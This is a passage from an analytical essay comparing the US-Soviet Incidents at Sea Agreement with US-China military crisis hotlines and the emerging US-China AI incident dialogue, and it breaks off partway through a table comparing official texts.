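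A year later the two governments extended part of the agreement to civilian vessels. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1973) records a protocol signed in Washington on 22 May 1973, in force the same day. Each side promised that its warships and military aircraft would not aim weapons at the other's non-military ships, including merchant and fishing vessels, or drop objects dangerously close to them. This suited Moscow, which had a large merchant fleet. The protocol does not set rules for how fishing boats must behave towards warships, a gap that later became a problem between the United States and China.

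### A destroyer and a carrier

Suppose an American carrier is about to launch aircraft while a Soviet destroyer follows it. The carrier turns into the wind and has to hold a steady course, because wind over the deck helps aircraft take off and land. At 25 knots, it covers about 840 yards a minute. If the destroyer cuts in and stops 2,000 yards ahead, the carrier will reach it in less than two and a half minutes.

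Without the agreement, the Soviet destroyer's captain can use the ordinary collision rules to disrupt the carrier's flight operations. When two powered ships are crossing, the one with the other on its right must give way, and the other must hold its course. The Soviet captain therefore places his ship ahead and to the right of the carrier and insists that the carrier turn. Under the rules, the carrier can signal that it cannot get out of the way because it is operating aircraft, but he can dispute whether it really is unable to turn. If the carrier turns, the launch stops, and aircraft waiting to land use up fuel. An American destroyer may try to push his ship aside, as Walker did in 1967. If his gun turrets are also pointing at the carrier, its captain has to decide whether this is harassment or the start of an attack.

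Under the agreement, a carrier signals that it is about to launch aircraft. A destroyer watching it must keep well clear and must not hinder the carrier or aim guns at it. The text makes an exception for a ship that the collision rules oblige to hold its course. But a captain who deliberately steers into that position has already failed to take early action to avoid embarrassing the ship he is watching, and has ignored the separate duty to stay out of the way of ships operating aircraft.

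Following the rules also makes an accident easier to recognise. If the destroyer's steering jams and it swings towards the carrier, its crew can hoist the signal for a ship that cannot manoeuvre. The American captain sees that signal on a ship that had been keeping its distance, with its guns in their normal position. He still has to avoid the ship, but he has less reason to think that someone ordered the turn.

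The agreement still allowed a Soviet destroyer to follow an American carrier and report its position, which in wartime could help Soviet missiles find the carrier. It made surveillance safer without ending it, which is probably why both navies could accept it.

### Complaining in private

The first annual review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel prepared the American delegation. He told its members not to posture, boast or show interest in Soviet secrets. He also told them to listen as much as they talked, accept that the Russians might sometimes be right, and be completely honest.

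Weinel then broke the last of these rules. An airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev took this as a frank admission, ordered breakfast, and told people for the rest of the visit what an honest man Weinel was. When Weinel flew to Moscow the next year, his hosts used their watches to time the delivery of his bags.

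Between reviews, a captain reported an unsafe manoeuvre to his own navy, which documented it and, if it seemed serious enough, contacted the other navy's attaché. The American naval staff had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers they intended to discuss with the Soviets. Keeping the discussions private made it easier for officers to admit mistakes. Peter Schoette, a diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral conceding that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and saying that the man would be punished.

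Both sides made complaints. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the American delegation raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped." Winkler also quotes him on a Soviet complaint about how American fighters approached Soviet bombers that flew out to meet American exercises, which led the US Navy to change its procedures. Lehman's account favours a programme he helped to oversee, but it is more credible because he admits that his own side changed its behaviour too.

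### From a hundred incidents to forty

People usually say that incidents fell from about 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40. Pedrozo says the drop had occurred two years after the agreement entered into force. He does not define an incident, and his only source for the numbers is a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral.

Other evidence also suggests that incidents became less frequent. Winkler writes that they fell substantially in the first decade. According to FAS, Lehman said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. But the exact figures deserve little weight, because people have counted very different things. In *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's 2017 book, Bogart says that Winkler lists some 250 adversarial encounters. At 100 a year, that many would occur in two and a half years. Unless the list leaves out the late 1960s,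 Winkler must have used a stricter definition than whoever counted 100 a year.

Even with one definition, differences in reporting would make the counts hard to compare. After 1972 American captains had somewhere to send a complaint, so they might have recorded minor events that earlier captains ignored, which would make the real fall larger than the recorded one. But officers who valued the agreement may have left small offences unreported to protect it. A single voyage could also change a year's total considerably. In April 1980 the United States alleged six violations in eight days around one ship, USS Harlan County, which would be 15 per cent of a yearly total of 40.

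The most serious gap in the data is the number of encounters. Incidents can fall because ships meet less often, even if their captains behave no better. A fall from 100 incidents to 40 would mean that the risk per encounter fell by 80 per cent if the two navies met twice as often after 1972, but by only 20 per cent if they met half as often. The abstract of Winkler's doctoral dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes several quiet years after the agreement, followed by changes in American policy and strategy that brought the two fleets into greater contact, while their conduct remained correct "with small exceptions". Less contact may therefore explain some of the early improvement, but it cannot explain the good behaviour in the later period.

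### How the agreement fared in bad years

The dissertation's abstract calls the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 the agreement's first major test. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and no serious incident occurred between them. Pedrozo partly credits the agreement. This record is more impressive than a quiet year would be, because so many ships in the same area created many chances for an incident. However, both governments had strong reasons to restrain their captains during a nearby war, and they might have done so without the agreement.

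In the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the USS Harlan County went to the Barents Sea to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises. American officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin, about the behaviour of Soviet ships and aircraft, and two more incidents followed. Cifrino, the Pentagon legal adviser, opposed postponing that year's review of the agreement and argued that it was the proper place to seek redress for such violations. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment. Their Soviet hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet *Navy* had not invaded Afghanistan.

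The best evidence for the agreement comes from the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin Island. The Soviet Navy then tried to interfere with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage, and the United States protested through the agreement's channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled the American message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said that the Soviets stopped.

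At the 1984 review, Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet delegates anxious to repair the damage and open about what their ships had done. These are the recollections of American officers, and a Soviet account might give another reason for the change, such as the end of the search. But U.S.-Soviet relations were about as bad as they had been since the Cuban missile crisis, so general goodwill probably doesn't explain it.

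The next interruption came from the American side, after a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American army officer, in March 1985. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed that year's naval review from May to November, although the killing did not involve either navy. Other military contacts were interrupted for much longer. At times in the 1980s, the naval agreement provided the only direct contact between the two armed forces, and officers used the meetings to raise other concerns.

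### The Black Sea, February 1988

On 12 February 1988 the Soviet frigate Bezzavetnyy ran alongside the American cruiser USS Yorktown in the Black Sea and struck it, and another Soviet ship hit the destroyer USS Caron. The American ships were sailing through Soviet territorial waters, and the Soviet captains were trying to force them out. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) notes that both American ships had been there two years earlier, when Soviet warships warned them and Moscow lodged a diplomatic protest.

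The two governments disagreed about *innocent passage*, the right of foreign ships to cross a country's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, provided they do nothing to threaten its peace or security. The United States held that warships had this right in any territorial sea without needing permission. The Soviet Union allowed foreign warships to use it only in certain lanes, and had designated none in the Black Sea. The US Navy sent Yorktown and Caron to show that it did not accept this limit, as part of a wider programme of challenging coastal states' maritime claims.

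The Incidents at Sea Agreement could not settle the dispute, partly because it applies on and over the high seas, and the ships collided in waters that both governments regarded as Soviet territorial sea. The governments disagreed about whether the law gave the American ships the right to be there, as Washington maintained.

Extending the agreement to territorial waters would not have solved the problem either. Encounter rules help when two captains want to pass safely and are unsure what the other will do. Here each side understood well enough that the American captains meant to sail through and the Soviet captains meant to stop them. An extra signal would not have changed their orders, and a rule requiring ships to keep clear would have favoured whichever side won the dispute over who was allowed to be there.

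Lawyers and diplomats had to resolve the dispute over innocent passage. In September 1989 the two governments issued a joint statement with a *Uniform Interpretation of Rules of International Law Governing Innocent Passage*. They agreed that all ships have the right to innocent passage without advance notice. They also set out how a coastal state could question whether a particular passage was innocent, and agreed to settle differences through diplomatic channels or other agreed means. Once the governments agreed on the law, captains on either side had much less reason to use their ships to make a legal point.

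### The rules, the channel or the times

The best-known early assessment is Sean Lynn-Jones's 1985 article in *International Security*, which called the agreement "A Quiet Success for Arms Control" in its title. The record supports calling it a success, but several other things changed around 1972, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the agreement.

Détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers in the early 1970s, helps explain why the two sides signed the agreement, but it does much less to explain why they kept to it. If incidents had fallen only because relations were good, they should have returned to their old level after the invasion of Afghanistan. Instead, the delegations held what Winkler calls cordial reviews in 1981, 1982 and 1983, during some of the worst years of the Cold War.

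Redden and Saunders think that fear of escalation was probably the most important motive for the agreement, though they concede there is too little information to weigh the causes precisely. By 1972 both sides had large nuclear arsenals and fleets that met all over the world. On this view, the two navies would have become more careful anyway, and the agreement mainly gave them a way to do it together. This is plausible, but a young captain cannot learn from fear of war alone how close is too close, nor can an admiral learn from it that his pilots' habits alarm the other side.

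Many of the rules restated duties that captains already had, so their wording seems to matter less than one might expect. The bans on mock attacks and the special duties of surveillance ships were more specific, so each navy could make definite complaints about violations and raise them at the annual review. Winkler's dissertation compares this navy-to-navy channel with ordinary diplomacy and finds that it did more to change how the two fleets behaved. Diplomats had exchanged notes and accusations over the air incidents of the 1940s and 1950s with mixed results.

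Institutional pride probably helped too. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Americans saw the agreement as technical, while the Soviet Navy saw it as political. The Soviet Navy was the only Soviet service to deal directly with its American counterpart, which raised its standing at home. Soviet admirals therefore had a reason beyond the safety of their ships to protect the agreement. *Incidents at Sea* (2019), a review of Winkler's book in the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs*, concludes from this history that navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it.

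Yuan Zhang, a Chinese historian, is more sceptical. In a summary of his talk at the Wilson Center, he argues that the agreement did not reduce tension between the two countries and "merely changed the form of confrontation". This fairly describes the 1980s, when the fleets continued to shadow each other and the rivalry remained intense. But the negotiators had set out to change the form of confrontation, and accidental deaths are less likely when ships keep their distance than when they ram each other.

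A comparison with Britain might help separate these explanations. According to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, twelve NATO members eventually made such agreements with Moscow, but the British one dates only from 1986. Between 1972 and 1986 the Royal Navy met the same Soviet fleet in the same political climate without an agreement of its own. If Soviet captains behaved just as well towards British ships in those years, then détente, fear of war or better discipline in the Soviet fleet would deserve most of the credit. If they behaved worse, the case for the agreement would be much stronger. The test would be imperfect, because Soviet captains trained to behave well around American ships might have done the same around British ones.

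The best current explanation is that fear of a wider war made both navies willing to show restraint, and that the rules and the private channel turned this willingness into specific changes in behaviour. The evidence for the channel is stronger than the evidence for the rules on their own. In 1983 Soviet ships broke the rules, which had been in force for eleven years, and the harassment stopped after the United States complained.

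### The agreement since the Cold War

Russia took over the Soviet Union's side of the agreement, which was still in force at the end of 2023, according to Winkler's article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Compliance has been uneven. In April 2016, Russian Su-24s repeatedly flew close to the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea, once within an estimated 30 feet. Two months later, American and Russian officials met in Naples and agreed to uphold the agreement, Stars and Stripes (2016) reported. The navies held their reviews in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017 and in Moscow in July 2018. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) lists Russian interceptions of American aircraft among the topics of such meetings.

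After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Winkler wrote that strained relations could justify withdrawing from agreements of this kind, but that the negotiators had designed the 1972 accord for such times. The agreement renews automatically every three years, but it works only if officers keep meeting and are willing to admit privately to a rival when one of their own pilots was at fault.

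## Why have the same tools worked less well between the United States and China?

Since 1998 the United States and China have set up or joined at least eight arrangements to prevent or manage military crises. Freeman and McFarland (2026) trace most of them in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, an article in War on the Rocks, and find that Beijing rarely uses the emergency links during a crisis.

### Eight arrangements since 1998

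| Arrangement | Date | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | January 1998 | Regular talks between officers about safety at sea and in the air |
| Leaders' link | April 1998 | A secure telephone line between the two presidents |
| Defense Telephone Link | February 2008 | A telephone line between the two defence ministries, with video since 2015 |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea | April 2014 | Voluntary signals and safety rules for Pacific navies |
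| Memorandum on major military activities | November 2014 | Voluntary notice of major military activities |
| Memorandum on air and maritime encounters | November 2014 | Non-binding encounter rules for ships, and from 2015 for aircraft |
| Joint staff dialogue mechanism | August 2017 | Direct contact between three-star officers |
| Crisis Communications Working Group | 2020 | Talks between defence officials on how to communicate in a crisis |

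William Cohen, the American defense secretary, and Chi Haotian, his Chinese counterpart, signed the maritime agreement in Beijing. It provides for annual meetings, as the 1972 agreement does, but contains no rules for encounters at sea, such as how close a Chinese ship may come to an American one ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America*, 1998).

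Under the agreement between the United States and China, an admiral or general leads each delegation at a yearly meeting of two or three days, and specialists meet in working groups. The delegations may discuss how ships should communicate when they meet, but they choose topics by consensus, so either side can keep a subject off the agenda. After an incident, either side can ask for a special meeting, but the other must agree to it. Either side can leave on three months' notice, half the notice the 1972 agreement requires.

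The United States and China adopted rules for military encounters only in 2014. That April, at a meeting in Qingdao, Pacific navies, including the American and Chinese ones, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. A bilateral memorandum in November set similar rules for American and Chinese warships, and an annex extended them to military aircraft in September 2015. None of these texts is legally binding, whereas in the 1972 agreement the American and Soviet governments each promised to instruct their captains to comply.

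### Calls that went unanswered

In May 1999, about a year after the leaders' hotline was set up, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington said the bombing was a mistake. President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days, and China suspended military contacts.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese J-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan Island, and the Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a retired admiral, telephoned the Chinese foreign ministry, which took twelve hours to answer.

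In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. The ship's crew acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone back but ignored the request. Freeman and McFarland find no sign that anyone used the Defense Telephone Link.

When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could reach his Chinese counterpart. China's foreign ministry then cancelled three sets of military talks, including the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement.

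In February 2023 American forces shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the Defense Telephone Link, which American officials thought was meant for such events. China refused the call, and its defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

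The link did work in the autumn of 2020. Chinese officials feared that President Trump might start a military crisis before the American election, and Milley used the link to assure his counterpart that this would not happen. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial meetings of former officials and scholars, who told the Pentagon about the Chinese fears. NATO had no such warning of Soviet fears during Able Archer in 1983.

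The failures show that Beijing is willing to leave an emergency line unanswered, but they are weak evidence of what it would do if it feared an imminent attack. In 1999, 2001 and 2023 the damage was already done when the Americans called, so the delay didn't leave anyone uncertain about an approaching force. August 2022 is more troubling, because senior American officials couldn't get through while Chinese forces were exercising around Taiwan. In 2020 Chinese leaders took the call when they thought American forces might be about to act.

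### More than 180 intercepts

The encounter rules have a mixed record too. In May 2023 a Chinese fighter crossed in front of an American surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea, and days later a Chinese destroyer cut across the path of an American destroyer. According to *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025), the United States called both manoeuvres unsafe, while China accused it of deliberately "provoking risk" by sending vessels near China's shores.

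In its 2023 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon counted more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. That was more than in the previous decade, so the yearly rate had risen at least fivefold. It also counted about 100 cases involving the aircraft and ships of American allies and partners. The rules for aircraft had existed since 2015 but did not prevent these incidents.

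These figures come from one side and depend on the Pentagon's judgement of what is risky. Like the Cold War counts, they leave out the number of encounters. Beijing would reject the counting method entirely, because it regards the American flight as the dangerous act and the intercept as the response.

American officials reported far fewer unsafe intercepts by Chinese aircraft after President Biden met President Xi Jinping in November 2023. If young pilots had caused the earlier rise through recklessness, which Soviet admirals feared in their own captains around 1970, a summit would hardly have ended it within weeks. The pilots were more likely carrying out a policy, and encounter rules do little about behaviour that a government wants.

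### Why Beijing is wary of guardrails

The main Chinese objection is that hotlines and encounter rules make it safer for American ships and aircraft to keep coming near China. The phrase "seatbelts for speeders" compares these tools to a seatbelt, which makes a crash less deadly and so may encourage a reckless driver to go faster. Freeman and McFarland add that Beijing thinks a code of conduct would also make the American patrols look legitimate.

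Suppose a rule halves the chance of an accident on each patrol. Accidents will then fall unless the number of patrols at least doubles. But Beijing objects to the patrols themselves, so it could consider itself worse off if they increased even slightly. The two governments could therefore agree about the rule's effect on safety and still disagree about whether it was a good idea.

The Soviet Union had less reason to think this way in 1972, because rules that protected surveillance also protected Soviet intelligence ships. Most encounters between American and Chinese forces, by contrast, happen close to China.

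Chinese scholars also point to the difference in strength. Freeman and McFarland cite Hu Bo of Peking University, who argues that it is harder for China to be as open as the United States because the two are not militarily balanced, as Washington and Moscow were. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing prioritizes building its ability to retaliate over reassurance, and keeps a high level of secrecy. A weaker state may gain from leaving a stronger one unsure how it will react, because the uncertainty could make the stronger state more careful. Some Chinese strategists even describe a crisis as an opportunity to show resolve and gain bargaining power, which a quick, reassuring phone call would waste.

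Refusing contact is also a way to protest. The defence ministry's remark about the "proper atmosphere" implies that the other side has to earn a conversation. When meetings take place, Chinese officials present them as evidence that the relationship is healthy. In Xinhua's *China says Hawaii meetings add positivity to military relations with US* (2025), defence spokesman Jiang Bin said the maritime talks contributed to a relationship of "equality, mutual respect, and peaceful coexistence". If talks signify good relations, holding them during a quarrel would suggest that the quarrel was minor. Suspending them is a convenient protest because the protesting side gives up little and can reverse the decision by meeting later. The United States protested the same way when Weinberger postponed the 1985 naval review with Moscow.

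A Chinese official who wanted to answer a hotline message might not be allowed to. According to Freeman and McFarland, information in the Chinese system flows mainly downwards, and a junior official who spoke directly to a foreign government could face charges of foreign influence. Nobody replies until the top leadership has agreed on a position, which may take days. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment interviewed by Mishra (*China*, 2024), describes an additional step in which a communications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, reportedly receives messages on the defence hotline first and then decides which military body should have them.

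Centralisation alone does not explain China's silence, because the Soviet system was also highly centralised and Moscow still used the hotline throughout the Six-Day War. Soviet leaders had also given their navy standing permission to discuss incidents with the Americans, so an admiral could admit a pilot's mistake without first asking the Politburo.

### Washington's answer

American officials hold that international law lets any country's ships and aircraft operate beyond another's territorial sea, but China claims a right to restrict foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Washington and Beijing have not settled this dispute, whereas Washington and Moscow settled a similar one over innocent passage in 1989, after the Black Sea collisions.

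The break in military talks that began in August 2022 is a rough test of the seatbelt argument. If talks made the Americans bolder, suspending them should have made the Americans more cautious. But American forces kept operating near China, and both of the 2023 encounters happened during the break. The test is weak, because the 2014 rules stayed in place and Washington may have kept up its patrols partly to avoid rewarding China for the suspension. Still, it is some evidence that the patrols don't depend heavily on the talks.

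China also says that crisis mechanisms distract from the root problem, which it sees as Washington's refusal to accept China's political system and "core interests". American officials have tried to address this objection while asking for more communication channels. According to the Pentagon, an American official at talks in December 2025 called US interests in the region "significant, but also scoped and reasonable" and linked military communication to the US president's aim of a stable peace.

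Freeman and McFarland recommend continuing to negotiate but expecting less. They favour low-profile meetings that neither side would think worth cancelling. They also support Ruhl's idea of a text line that lets the recipient confirm that a message has arrived without replying to it. A duty officer could send that confirmation without political clearance, so Washington would at least know that Beijing had the message. Even this would help only if Chinese leaders approved the arrangement in advance.

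### Meetings that lapsed and came back

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks about shared risks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see practical or strategic value in them. Their main precedent is the 1998 maritime agreement.

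The agreement has lasted. It was in place when the aircraft collided in 2001, and the two sides held a special meeting in Guam that September about the accident. Meetings stopped after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and resumed in April 2024. Chinese officers went to Honolulu in November 2025 for what U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025) calls semi-annual talks. The two sides met again in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai that November, when they reviewed how both were following the 2014 encounter rules (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026).

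The US-China talks have resumed after each break, but they have been less reliable than the Soviet reviews. Weinberger delayed one Soviet review by six months, whereas the Chinese suspension lasted well over a year. It is also hard to tell whether the meetings change what pilots and captains do. No public account of the US-China talks matches Admiral Foley's account of 1983, in which an American complaint stopped Soviet harassment. The 1998 agreement keeps the details of the talks between the two sides, so a similar success might be secret.

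Continuing to hold scheduled meetings is also weak evidence of how a government will respond in an emergency. A delegation can prepare for a meeting in Shanghai for months and clear its script with the leadership, but an urgent call comes without warning, often when relations are at their worst.

Relations have lately been much better. AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels* reports that in November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the two militaries would set up new channels and said that ties had "never been better". Wu reported that after Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments pledged to speed up work on military crisis communications and to establish a separate channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says the militaries agreed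 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", and lists this pledge after the visit's eight numbered results.

Progress since then has been modest. The Crisis Communications Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on the Department of War's account, calls the talks annual, but this was only the group's fourth meeting in six years. The officials agreed that practical measures were important and discussed additional channels. Two weeks later, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian news item, relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the memorandum, so Beijing is not always the reluctant party. When Trump and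 Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but the Global Times report mentions no signed memorandum.

In Shenzhen, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms so that "misjudgments occur less", which is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese leaders see no value in them. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contact suggests an effort to make the stability between the two leaders last. The next serious quarrel will test that effort, since past suspensions came when relations broke down.

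### Five conditions

Trust does not seem to be necessary. The Soviet and American navies dealt honestly with each other in 1983 and 1984 while their governments barely spoke. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) similarly says that "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has sustained its own unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts on AI and security. A comparison of the two records suggests five other conditions:

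1. Both sides recognise the event as a danger to themselves.
2. Each government controls the people whose actions could cause a crisis.
3. There is time to reply before someone has to act.
4. Each side knows whom to contact, and that person has permission to answer.
5. Neither side gains from keeping the other unsure.

Recognition of a shared danger is the best-supported explanation. It accounts for the difference between China's response in 2020, when Beijing feared an attack, and its response to the balloon, when it saw a grievance. Zhao considers disagreement about what counts as risky military behaviour a major reason for China's reluctance to engage. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' statements after their May 2026 summit and finds that they meant different things by "strategic stability". The Soviet record also fits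 this explanation. Encounter rules worked when both navies saw a collision as an accident to avoid, and failed in 1988 when Soviet captains collided with American ships on purpose. But recognition was not enough in 2001. Beijing must have known that a pilot was dead and a foreign military aircraft was on Hainan, yet Prueher still waited twelve hours.

The 1972 rules covered naval crews under orders. In March 2009 two fishing trawlers were among five Chinese vessels that harassed the American surveillance ship Impeccable south of Hainan, and neither the 1972 agreement nor the later U.S.-China ones would have applied to the trawlers' crews. Beijing can also deny sending a fishing boat more easily than it can deny sending a destroyer. But control over crews does not guarantee restraint. The fall in intercepts after November 2023 suggests that Beijing could have restrained its pilots earlier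 and chose not to.

How quickly a government must respond depends on the event. In 1967 Kosygin answered the notice about the Liberty in about an hour. The twelve-hour delay in 2001 did little harm because the aircraft was already on the ground. The same delay could be disastrous if Chinese commanders saw a formation of unexplained aircraft on radar. Better equipment will not help much when the delay comes from waiting for leaders to meet. Encounter rules avoid this delay because governments make the political decision in advance, and a captain can follow the rule without calling anyone.

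Under the 1972 agreement, an American officer with a complaint knew that it would go to the Soviet naval attaché. An American defense secretary who calls Beijing may not know who will receive the message, and China's defence minister does not command its forces. By contrast, Zhao says the two countries' space hotline lets an American operations centre send warnings of satellite collisions to its Chinese counterpart without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy. He also mentions proposals for a direct line between China's Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea, and the US Indo-Pacific Command. The Pentagon wants more talks at that level, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Navy*, a report on the 2025 Hawaii meeting. With a direct line, messages would no longer be routed through Zhongnanhai, the Chinese leadership's compound, but the officer who answered would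 still need permission to give a useful reply.

Even Washington and Moscow did not fully meet the condition about ambiguity. They left submerged submarines out of the 1972 agreement, but it still worked for surface ships and aircraft. Rivals can therefore sometimes leave out the areas where secrecy is useful and make rules for the rest. This is harder with China because some of its strategists value ambiguity about how it would respond to ordinary American patrols, and those patrols are what the rules are meant to cover.

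Beijing may become more interested in rules for encounters at sea as its navy operates farther from home, as Moscow did before 1972. Chinese warships now sail off Alaska, and the more often they do, the more Beijing stands to gain from American captains who behave predictably. If China asked to make the 2014 encounter rules binding, that would be a good sign that its leaders had recognized this benefit.

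## What have the United States and China agreed about AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Each government described the channel in one sentence, without explaining who would answer it or what either side would have to report. The two governments had been in occasional contact for the previous two years, but they often wanted to discuss different things.

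### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the two governments recognised the need for formal talks on AI, and six months later they held the first official dialogue in Geneva. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

One reason was that the two governments sent different kinds of delegates. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The news article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake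 Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, told the article's reporters that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

The two sides also had different purposes for the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the Chinese approach to earlier climate dialogues, which were partly technical and partly a way to steady the relationship overall. The American side, under the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised forum for managing AI risks. This difference could matter in an emergency, because a government that holds AI talks partly to show that relations are good has a reason to stop them when relations turn bad, as Beijing did with military talks in 2022.

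In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes this as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but that is broader than what the leaders affirmed. Command and control includes the sensors and software used to detect incoming missiles. If an AI system misread radar data and reported an attack, and a president then ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision, so the launch would be consistent with what the leaders affirmed.

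Neither side gave up much by making the statement, since neither had announced any wish to give the decision to a machine, and they set up no way to check compliance. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal", meaning only that it showed the two countries could agree on something about AI. He also said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. Official talks did not resume for more than two years after Geneva. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (2026) found this gap remarkable given the speed of AI development, and also pointed to the growing number of incidents involving frontier models.

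### From Beijing to New York, 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI estimated in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Criminals with such a model could attack Chinese networks as well as American ones, so the two governments shared a danger that did not depend on theories about runaway AI.

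Trump and Xi met in Beijing the following month. In an interview during the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the delegations were discussing AI guardrails. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and said Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead.

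On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs noted that the White House had made no formal announcement by the next day. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would hold the first such dialogue under Trump before Xi's visit to Washington.

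Bessent led the American side. In the weeks before the talks, he publicly warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). On 20 September, he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the two sides agreed to continue talking about AI safety and that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

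The phrase "threaten national security" is vague, but it is at least a start toward a *reporting threshold*, the agreed level of seriousness at which one side should notify the other. For example, an official could use it to rule out reporting a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Neither government repeated the phrase when announcing the agreement five days later.

### Comparing the American and Chinese texts

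Trump and Xi ended their talks in Washington on 25 September 2026 without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written that day for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation. Late that night, the White House published its account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own list of results on 26 September, with AI in seventh place.

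*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* printed the two passages on AI together. They differ as follows:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
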